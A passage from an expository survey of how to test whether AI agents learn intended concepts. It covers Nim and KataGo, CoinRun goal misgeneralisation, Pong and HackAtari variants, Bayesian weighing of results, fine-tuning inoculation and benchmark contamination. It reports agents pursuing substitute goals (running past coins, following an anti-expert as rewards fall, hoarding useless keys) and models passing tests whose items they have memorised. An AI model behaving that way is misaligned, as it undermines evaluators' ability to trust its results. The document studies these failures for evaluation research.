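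The rule depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even), which Zhou and Riis argue makes it unusually hard for a neural network to learn. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but in Nim a single hidden heap can make the rest of the board uninformative. A network therefore gains no accuracy by learning to use only part of the position. In self-play, the network's training targets are also unreliable at first, because poor players often lose winning positions.

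Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The network's first choice of move was right far more often than a random move with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. Its accuracy in predicting the winner fell from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

A network that always forecast a win would also score 90% with five heaps, because the player to move is losing in only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions. With seven heaps, the same constant forecast would be right about 94% of the time, far more often than the trained network's 50%. The agent's choice of moves is better evidence that it learned something with five heaps and very little with seven. The network was small and the search examined at most 100 continuations per move, so a larger system might do better.

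Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. An agent that has memorised the opening move of taking the whole heap of 2 will always win, because every later move removes one heap, so it is a champion without any concept of parity. KataGo is strictly neither, since it loses to an adversary from the normal starting position.

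Zhou and Riis also examined a chess position built to work like a version of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but the search corrected this almost immediately. In another position, Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. Both examples were selected and come from an older network, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

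### Life-and-death problems with proven answers

Go books contain thousands of life-and-death problems, in which the reader must find a move that saves or kills a group. They would be natural tests of the concept that KataGo applies unreliably, provided the printed answers are right and complete.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that proves its answers. The program searches until a group of stones is captured or so secure that the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. To save time, it identifies the part of the board that matters to the proof and ignores enemy moves elsewhere. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each.

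For two of the problems, the solver found a correct first move that the book does not accept. In one case, the book rejects the move because the group survives with less territory. In the other, the book gives only one correct answer, and the solver found a second. A test based on the book would fail an agent for playing either move, although both save the group. A proof also shows whether a program's forecast is wrong, even when the program makes the same error on both boards, which a consistency check would miss.

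The solver's own neural network made some large errors of this kind. In one problem, Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing back. The network rated a position from this line at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black was winning. In a similar problem, it rated the losing side at 0.99, and the search eventually corrected this to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data.

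We can't infer an error rate for strong Go programs from these examples. An amateur expert chose seven of the solved problems because they were interesting, and the network is much smaller than KataGo's and learned to save groups quickly, not to win whole games. Running KataGo on all 83 problems, with and without search, would be more informative.

A solver could also help build matched pairs. A tester could move one stone in a position with a living group, use the solver to prove that the group can now be captured, and check whether the program's forecast and move change too. This is practical for small groups in a corner, but the large rings that defeat KataGo would probably take far longer to solve.

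## Do video-game agents pursue the goal or something that usually goes with it?

It can be unclear what goal an agent trained on a video game is pursuing, whereas KataGo is clearly playing to win even when it misjudges a ring-shaped group. The reward often comes from a single object, such as a coin. If the object is always in the same spot during training, the agent may have learned only to go to that spot, so researchers move the object and see where the agent goes.

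### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Software generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to get through levels in general rather than memorise a sequence of moves.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also includes the experiment with cheese in the corner of the maze. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that just runs to the right. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

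The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles well, so their skills had carried over to the new levels, but the goal had not. CoinRun has since become a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin. They measured the first on levels like those in training and the second on levels with a randomly placed coin.

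### What an indifferent agent would score

A randomly placed coin will sometimes lie on the agent's route to the right-hand end. An agent that is not pursuing coins will then pick it up by accident, and the game will record a success. The share of levels in which the agent gets the coin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often such accidents happen.

Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would touch the coin without seeing it. This gives a baseline score for an agent that is indifferent to coins but otherwise plays normally. Only a result clearly above this baseline is evidence that the agent responds to the coin.

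Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level during training missed it less often than the baseline predicts. Seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat, though they still usually ran past it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a baseline, this raw rate could mislead readers into concluding that the agent goes for the coin more often than not.

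The baseline was a program that always moves right, choosing at random between running, jumping and moving down. It got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent was only 3.63 percentage points better than this program, which can't see anything.

With 50,000 levels, chance would rarely shift the agent's rate by more than half a point, so the gap is probably real. But it may have nothing to do with coins. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it covers more of each level and runs into more coins. The invisible coin is a better baseline in this respect, because it compares the trained agent with an equally skilled agent that can't see the coin. The two studies used different baselines, so their scores can't be compared directly.

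The correction for guessing that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied to language models also works here, with the baseline in place of chance. The standard agent achieved 3.63 / 44.5, or about 8%, of the possible improvement over the baseline. The table gives this percentage for all four agents that Armstrong and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Room above baseline used |
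|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% | 36% |

ACE is a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where Armstrong and some of his colleagues worked. The agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidates for the goal, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then look at one picture for each candidate and pick the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

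Part of ACE's advantage may come from this practice on the new levels, which the standard agent didn't have. The comparison also covers only one game and comes from the company that sells the method.

The agents' behaviour in individual levels is more convincing than the averages. In one level, the standard agent had passed the coin and was jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin. An agent that just runs to the right will never turn back to pick something up, so a tester could make the test more informative by always putting the coin where the agent has to turn back or make a detour to reach it. This would remove most of the accidental successes and most of the need for a baseline.

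### A wrong goal or no goal

When an agent misses the coin, we have to decide whether it was pursuing something else or just blundering about. In CoinRun this is usually obvious from watching, but Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

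The first line gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second gives its probability if the agent is a "device", which has no goal and reacts in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device.

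The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, with four kinds of path they constructed themselves. The middle columns of the table give −log p, so a smaller number means the explanation fits better. The last column gives the resulting probability that the path came from something with a goal.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
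| Goal moved, straight to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, mostly random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Start and goal moved, straight to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The criterion separates the lost agent in the third row from the other three. It can't separate the second row from the fourth, because both paths lead efficiently to a definite place. To tell those two apart, we need to know the reward. Since no trained agent produced these paths, the table shows only that the definition works as intended in a simple case. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

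In the DeepMind study *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that runs past the coin because it could never learn to turn round would have failed for lack of ability. The ACE result suggests that CoinRun agents meet this condition, since 100,000 further steps produced one that turns back, whereas the standard agent had trained for 200 million.

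Shah and colleagues' definition, like the first, concerns only behaviour. They say an agent has a goal in a given situation if it does some task well there.

One of their own examples shows the difference between the two kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game. It gets a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. In training, it shares the world with an expert, a scripted player that knows the order, and learns to visit the spheres correctly by following the expert.

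Shah and colleagues then turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from one wrong sphere to the next. It kept following as its reward fell, although its input includes its past rewards, which it could have used to notice the mistake.

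An agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse, which requires skill. BERT's scores on HANS, which were far below chance, were informative for the same reason. Shah and colleagues didn't design the agent to fail this way. Other researchers had built it to study how agents learn from one another.

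### Which substitute did the agent learn?

The behaviour of the CoinRun agents fits more than one rule. They might have learned to run to the right, or to head for the wall at the end of the level, which was always next to the coin in training. Placing the coin randomly doesn't show which rule they learned, because both lead past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there, or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

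The result was different for the critic, another part of the same network. The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic forecasts the reward still to come. The actor learns to make moves that lead to high forecasts. The researchers compared the critic's forecasts for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The forecasts were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

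In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's forecast of reward was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. In training, moving right always led to the wall, but in these levels the actor kept moving right after passing through it, even as the critic's forecast fell. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough, because an actor trained by a critic that forecasts reward perfectly could still learn its own substitute for the goal.

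Another experiment resembles the earlier example of green and red exits. The researchers trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so location was no help, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. In the 102 trials where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (a 95% interval of about 81 to 94%), following the original object's colour rather than its shape.

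But all the test mazes had the same combination of colours, so the agent may have been avoiding red rather than seeking yellow. Mazes with a blue line and a yellow gem, or a red line and a blue gem, would help distinguish these explanations.

In these experiments, the substitute and the goal always coincided during training. Langosco and colleagues also tested a case where they didn't, using mazes that contain keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

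The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. This delayed the remaining rewards, which made them worth less under its training objective. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only show what the agent is already carrying. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to do this.

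The researchers suggest that the agents pursued keys because keys signal success more often than opened chests do. More generally, they expect an agent to adopt a substitute that is easier to learn than the real goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. The first reason resembles the explanation for why language models rely on cues that are easy to extract. However, none of these experiments measured how easy each feature was to learn, so the explanation remains a conjecture for video games.

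### How much variation in training is enough?

If the agents run right because the coin was always on the right, moving it in some of the training levels should help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents do much better, and larger shares helped further.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can keep pursuing the wrong goal if levels that penalise this are rare enough. In CoinRun, such levels were evidently common enough at 2% to make a large difference. But we can't treat 2% as a general threshold, because the result comes from one game in which the coin is easy to see and getting it ends the level.

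The problem was harder to correct in the maze with the cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region, rather than placing the cheese at random in a few mazes. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

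The two experiments use different games and different kinds of variation. When the cheese is always near the corner, an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese and loses little time. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level misses the entire reward. A few cases that clearly contradict the substitute may therefore be more useful than many that contradict it slightly. Confirming this would require testing both kinds of variation in the same game.

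Varied training levels help an agent learn the intended goal only if they separate that goal from what usually goes with it. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels with different obstacles and layouts, and learned to get through unfamiliar levels. But the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

Shah and colleagues found that even the length of the training games can determine whether this happens. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then collect apples.

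One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it usually destroyed the monsters early but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200, because both had often played with no monsters left.

Any agent that wanders around the grid will pick up some shields by accident, so the researchers compared the trained agents with one that moved at random. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer games collected shields at about the random rate, which suggests that they were no longer seeking them. The agent trained on short games collected more shields, but it also collected some apples, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

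By destroying the monsters, this agent itself created the situation in which shields no longer help it earn points, without anyone having to move anything. Shah and colleagues describe a second such case, in which an agent earns points for chopping down trees that grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting faster always earned it more points. It became so fast that it removed nearly all the trees, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

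They interpret this as the goal "chop as fast as possible" replacing "chop sustainably". The evidence is weaker than in the other examples, because an agent that pursued the most points in the long run, but had not yet learned how trees grow back, would behave the same way. A test would have to show that the agent could already predict the shortage and chopped the trees anyway.

### Following the paddle in Pong

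Researchers designed the CoinRun levels so that the coin and the end of the level coincide, but the Atari game Pong already had a similar correlation. In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good indication of the ball's height. An agent can therefore do well by tracking that paddle instead of the ball.

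Freezing the opponent's paddle can reveal whether the agent tracks the ball or the paddle, because a frozen paddle carries no information about the ball. Playing more games against the same opponent can't reveal this. The table shows how an agent following each rule would behave in these two situations and in a third that a tester could add.

| Situation | "Follow the ball" | "Follow the opponent's paddle" |
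|---|---|---|
| Normal game | Returns the ball | Returns the ball |
| Opponent's paddle frozen | Returns the ball | Misses, except by luck |
| Opponent's paddle moves, ball invisible | Misses, except by luck | Plays about as well as before |

A frozen opponent is also much easier to beat, since it can return only the balls that happen to hit its paddle. A person who can play Pong should find this version almost trivial, but agents trained on the normal game often fail to catch the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, credit this finding to a 2024 paper and model a much larger study on it.

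An agent could also combine the two rules, using the positions of both the ball and the paddle. Freezing the paddle would then make it play worse without making it helpless. In that case, the third row of the table would be useful because it measures how far the paddle alone can guide the agent, just as the invisible coin test measured how far an agent gets without seeing the coin. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent's moves are another way to investigate this.

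### Making the game easier

An agent may fail a changed version of a game only because the new version is harder. Faster enemies or a more complicated level would lower the score even of an agent that had learned exactly what its designers wanted. According to Delfosse and colleagues, most tests of robustness in reinforcement learning make the task more complex in this way, and people also have trouble maintaining their scores on such tasks.

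They instead make the game simpler. If an agent has learned to follow the ball in Pong, it can play against a frozen opponent exactly as it did before and should score at least as well. So if its score falls, difficulty can't be the reason. The agent must have depended on something that the simplification changed, even if a good player doesn't need it.

To make such changes, they used HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The 2025 study lists 32 variations of 17 games, although it also gives the number as 30. On the project's web page, Delfosse and Blüml give another example besides Pong, a game in which the player has to cross a road while avoiding traffic. In an easier version no cars are moving, but agents that could cross the road in the normal game fail to cross it.

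The researchers tested agents trained with several algorithms, including IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent gather experience in parallel for a central learner. IMPALA's performance fell by more than 50% on 10 of 15 games. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents used a different learning algorithm but a network based on IMPALA's, so the two sets of results concern related systems.

A drop of this size on two thirds of the games makes it unlikely that Pong is a special case, but some of the other results are less informative. In Pong, the change directly targets a specific cue the agent may rely on, the opponent's paddle. An agent's failure to cross an empty road shows that it had not learned a general rule for getting to the other side, but not what it relied on instead. It might have timed its steps by the movement of particular cars, or the unusual picture might have disrupted its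 choice of moves in a way that involves no identifiable rule. Separating these possibilities would take further variations, such as a road on which only some of the cars have stopped.

The size of a drop in score is also hard to interpret without a baseline like the one used for CoinRun. If an agent's score halves, the remaining points could come from a partial grasp of the game or from rewards that almost any sequence of moves would earn. An agent that moves at random in the simplified game would give a lower limit. A simple program that follows the suspected cue would be even more useful, because its score would show whether the cue can account for the agent's result.

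### How people managed the same changes

Whether a change makes a game easier is partly a matter of judgement, so Delfosse and colleagues also had people play the original and modified games. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept the results of 128, according to the study's appendix (the main text gives 134 at one point). People generally coped with the simplified versions without the large drops in performance that the agents showed.

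Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, since people also did worse on the modified version. By the study's own reasoning, a drop in an agent's score on this game is therefore weak evidence that the agent relies on a shortcut, because the change may have made the game harder. The human comparison was needed because the researchers would otherwise have had only their own opinion that the variation was a simplification. It is also best to check the overall count of failures against the human result for each game and leave out any variation that people found harder.

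The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the study's title suggests. Before playing Pong, people already know what a ball is and that an opponent who doesn't move is easy to beat. The agents learned only from the original game, where the opponent's paddle always followed the ball. The human results confirm that someone who has the concept can handle the change, but they don't show that a person would have acquired the concept from the same experience as the agents.

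The agents' experience may also be easy to improve. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. Similarly, an agent that played against a frozen paddle in a few of its training games might learn to watch the ball. To check whether it had learned something general, a researcher would have to test it on variations it hadn't trained on, such as a paddle that moves at random.

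### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Most of these agents learn from the pixels on the screen, so they have to work out that a few bright dots are a ball and a longer bar is a paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also tested object-based agents, whose input describes the objects in the game directly. These agents' performance fell too, but by less.

Some of the pixel-based agents' failures may begin with perception. A changed picture can disturb a network that reads pixels even when the change is irrelevant to the right move, while a list of objects may stay almost the same. Part of the drop would then reflect sensitivity to unfamiliar images rather than a shortcut in choosing moves.

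An object-based agent can still learn the shortcut in Pong because the opponent's paddle is one of the objects. The paddle's height predicts the ball's position as well in a list of positions as it does on the screen. Describing the objects removes irrelevant visual detail, but the agent still has to learn which object matters. Removing the opponent's paddle from the list during training would force the agent to use the ball, but only because the designer already knew which cue to remove.

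## What does a pass or a failure prove?

An agent that misses the ball in Pong when the opponent's paddle is frozen may have been following the paddle, or the unusual picture may have disrupted it in some other way. An agent that passes may use the concept, or it may follow another rule that happens to give the same move. One result rarely decides between the two explanations, but it can make one more likely than the other, and we can calculate by how much.

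### Weighing a result

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | concept) / P(result | rival)

The odds compare the explanation that the agent uses the concept with the explanation that it follows one particular rival rule. P(result | concept) is the probability of the result if the agent uses the concept, and P(result | rival) is the probability of the result if it follows the rival rule. In the table, an agent that uses the concept has a 95% chance of passing an item.

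| Rival rule's chance of passing | A pass favours | A failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | the concept, 9.5 to 1 | the rival, 18 to 1 |
| 50% | the concept, 1.9 to 1 | the rival, 10 to 1 |
| 90% | the concept, 1.06 to 1 | the rival, 2 to 1 |

A pass in the bottom row is almost no evidence that the agent uses the concept, and adding more items of the same kind helps only slowly. It would take 42 passes in a row to equal a single pass in the top row. Even an agent that uses the concept fails one item in twenty, so it would need about 135 items on average to provide that much evidence. For the same reason, BERT's near-perfect scores on the control cases in HANS were no evidence that it used sentence structure, because a model that only checked for shared words would have done just as well.

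The odds before the test matter too. If the cue is much easier to extract than the concept, we might start by thinking the rival rule is 20 times as likely as the concept. After one pass in the top row, the rival rule is still about twice as likely, but after two passes the concept is 4.5 times as likely. This assumes that the two items are independent, so two recoloured copies of one maze don't count as two items.

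The calculation also covers only the rivals that the tester has listed. An unlisted rule may make a pass just as likely as the concept does, and then no number of passes will count against it.

An unfamiliar way of passing is not necessarily a rival rule. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object to assuming that a system lacks an ability just because it does the task differently from people. For example, a network that adds numbers by an odd but general method can add, but one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones. A rule is a rival only if it fails in some cases, and the tester has to find those cases.

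### The rival rule in Hex

In the bridge test for the Hex agent, Black has pieces on e5 and f6, both connected to Black's edges, and White has an almost complete chain along rows 5 and 6. White attacks at e6 and Black must reply at f5. As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the agent could pass by following the rule "interrupt the opponent's chain". An agent that uses the bridge concept and one that only follows this rule are about equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however many boards the agent gets right.

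The test's design causes this problem. After White's attack, each player needs only one more cell to win, and it has to be the same cell for both. If the cells were different, both players could fill theirs and complete winning chains that cross, which is impossible in Hex. So on such a board, the same move always answers the attack, completes the player's own chain and interrupts the opponent's.

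The rival rule in its broadest form can't be separated from good play, because Hex has no draws and stopping every white chain is the same as completing a black one. A tester therefore needs a narrower version, such as "block whichever white chain needs the fewest cells". The board proposed below, which was not part of the Hex study, would separate this narrower rule from the concept of a bridge.

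- Black has e1, e2, e4, e5 and f6 to f9, plus two pieces in a far corner to make the numbers equal.
- White has a6 to d6 and g5 to i5, as before, plus d4, f3 and g4.
- It is Black's turn, and White has not yet attacked the bridge between e5 and f6.

The white chain closest to completion needs only e6 and f5, the two cells of the bridge, so an agent that follows the rival rule will play one of them. Black doesn't need to defend the bridge yet, because if White plays either cell, Black can play the other. The danger is the gap at e3. If Black spends the turn on the bridge, White plays e3, which touches d4 and f3. White can then join d4 to c6 through either of two cells, and f3 to g4 through either of two others, so Black has lost. An agent that uses the concept leaves the bridge alone and can win by playing e3.

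The original test would be the control, because both rules lead to f5 there. Other black moves may also win on the new board, so the tester should use a perfect player such as MoHex to list all the winning moves and count any of them as a pass. The network's own first choice would again be more informative than the search's choice.

### Failures that have other causes

The odds of 18 to 1 against an agent that fails depend on the assumption that an agent using the concept would pass 95% of the time. If something else in the test makes such an agent fail half the time, the odds are only 1.8 to 1.

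Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show it. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface. So they may drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

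A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but the only reason might be the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

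The claim that an agent has a concept but something kept it from showing it can excuse any failure, so the claim should come with a prediction. If a particular obstacle caused the failure, the agent should pass once that obstacle is removed.

**A model can fail a test because the situation is too unfamiliar.** Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

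But if an agent passes control cases that are equally strange, strangeness can't explain why it fails the others.

**The agent had nothing to gain.** An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still leave a mark on its body because the mark doesn't bother it. The Hex agent's moves into dead cells may have a similar explanation, since it made them in games where a wasted move might do no harm. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened in the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called AlphaGo's move 167 "slack", but AlphaGo may already have evaluated the position as won.

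A better test of dead cells, also a proposal, would add a dead cell to positions where Black loses by passing. Filling that cell would then lose too, because it is as bad as passing. Black should also have several winning moves, since a single one would reveal the answer.

Each board would also need a second version, in which a small change to the neighbouring pieces means the cell is no longer dead and is one of the winning moves. An agent that uses the concept should avoid the cell on the first board and rate it highly on the second. If the agent still fills dead cells when doing so loses the game, indifference can no longer be the reason.

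**The expected answer was wrong.** For two Go problems, a solver proved that moves marked wrong in the printed solutions were correct, and some benchmark sentences have labels that most people reject. When a system fails few items, even a small share of wrong labels can account for most of its failures. Suppose 6 of 100 labels are wrong and a system fails 9 items. If it answered all 6 mislabelled items correctly, only 3 of its failures are real.

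Sometimes a model fails a test because of the answers it is allowed to give. Image classifiers confidently labelled certain patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "black and white bars". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction, people's choices agreed with the classifiers' more often than chance would predict.

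**Another skill was missing.** A language model may know which of two sentences is grammatical but have trouble following an instruction to reply "1" or "2". According to Millière and Rathkopf, comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences often produces better results than asking it to choose.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which skill a failing model lacks. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. One group concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. The two explanations predict different results. If counting is the problem, a model that can run code should solve the puzzles, and one that can't should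 also fail at plain counting in a shuffled alphabet.

A system may also need more time to compute. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its first answer was therefore poor evidence of what it could work out. AlphaZero's search raises the same issue, so a tester should report results for several search sizes.

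These replies don't explain every failure. Firestone describes a study of nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learned several other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance on this one. They chose between the same two answers as people did, and their pictures were no blurrier. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

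Even this is evidence only about those networks, not all similar ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They report that feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers, may not be necessary for such tasks, contrary to earlier suggestions.

### Does a little training remove the failure?

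An agent may fail because its training never gave it a reason to use the concept. Most image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Firestone cites researchers who retrained classifiers on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, and the classifiers then began to classify by shape. They had already been able to use shape, or at least to learn to use it, but their original training had not required it.

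Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a general method. They start with a model that does well on its original test and badly on a challenge set. They train it further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, then test it on both the original test and new challenge items. They describe three outcomes:

- **The model now does well on both.** The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model had no trouble learning from them.
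- **Neither score changes.** The weakness lies in the model, which can't adapt even after some exposure.
- **The original score falls.** The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way, for example because it contains a cue of its own.

They tried this on six challenge sets, with two models for each. Five contain sentence pairs with the same kind of labels as MNLI. The sixth adds a misleading sentence to passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

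| Challenge set | What the items contain | Challenge score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Recovers | Holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Recovers | Holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | Little change | Holds |
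| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Recovers | Falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end | Recovers about 60% of the gap | Falls |

On the first two sets, ESIM recovered over 90% of the gap after only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI. Such a small sample is unlikely to have taught it much about language, so its initial failure was weak evidence of a deep limitation. But ESIM could have recovered simply by learning to ignore a fixed phrase, without understanding why "and true is true" adds nothing.

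The numerical items show that a recovery can be misleading. It seems unlikely that 100 examples taught ESIM arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80%. For instance, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were labelled "neutral". In the reading test, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could learn to skip the last sentence.

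*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off when it fine-tuned a table-reasoning version of RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model's score on the altered tables improved, but its scores on the original tests fell.

Inoculation therefore helps explain a failure but doesn't show what the model has learned instead. To find out, the tester has to hold back whole types of item. The HANS paper did this and found that BERT failed completely on some passives despite its perfect score.

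KataGo's practice positions worked much like an inoculation, and a test that used only the original adversary would have missed the weakness that remained.

### After the test becomes training data

Publishing a test can accidentally expose later models to it, as inoculation does deliberately, because the items may end up in their training data. Another possible explanation for a pass is then that the model has learned the answers or the regularities of this particular test.

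Suppose a model that uses the concept passes an item 95% of the time, whether or not it has trained on the test. A model that relies on a shortcut passes 10% of the time if it hasn't trained on the test and 90% of the time if it has. If we know the model hasn't trained on the test, a pass is 9.5 times as likely from a model that uses the concept as from one that relies on the shortcut. If we think there is an even chance that it has, the shortcut model's overall chance of passing is 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.9. If we know it has, the ratio is only 1.06.

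When a model has seen the test items during training, its failures lose much less value as evidence than its passes do. If it still gets the items wrong, it is unlikely to use the concept, unless the labels are wrong or it lacks another skill the test requires. An old, public test is therefore still useful for finding weaknesses, but much less useful for ruling them out.

A model's training data can include a benchmark's items even before the benchmark is published. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% reuse items from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

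New items make a pass informative again only if they also break the regularities in the old ones. A model that had learned which label goes with each HANS template would correctly label a thousand new sentences from the same templates. To break such regularities in Hex, the tester could keep the bridge but change the threat around it.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Psychologists call this question construct validity. A construct is something we can't measure directly, such as intelligence, so a test can only provide indirect evidence about it. Using a concept is a construct in this sense. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which discusses evaluations of AI agents, lists three ways to check a test's validity:

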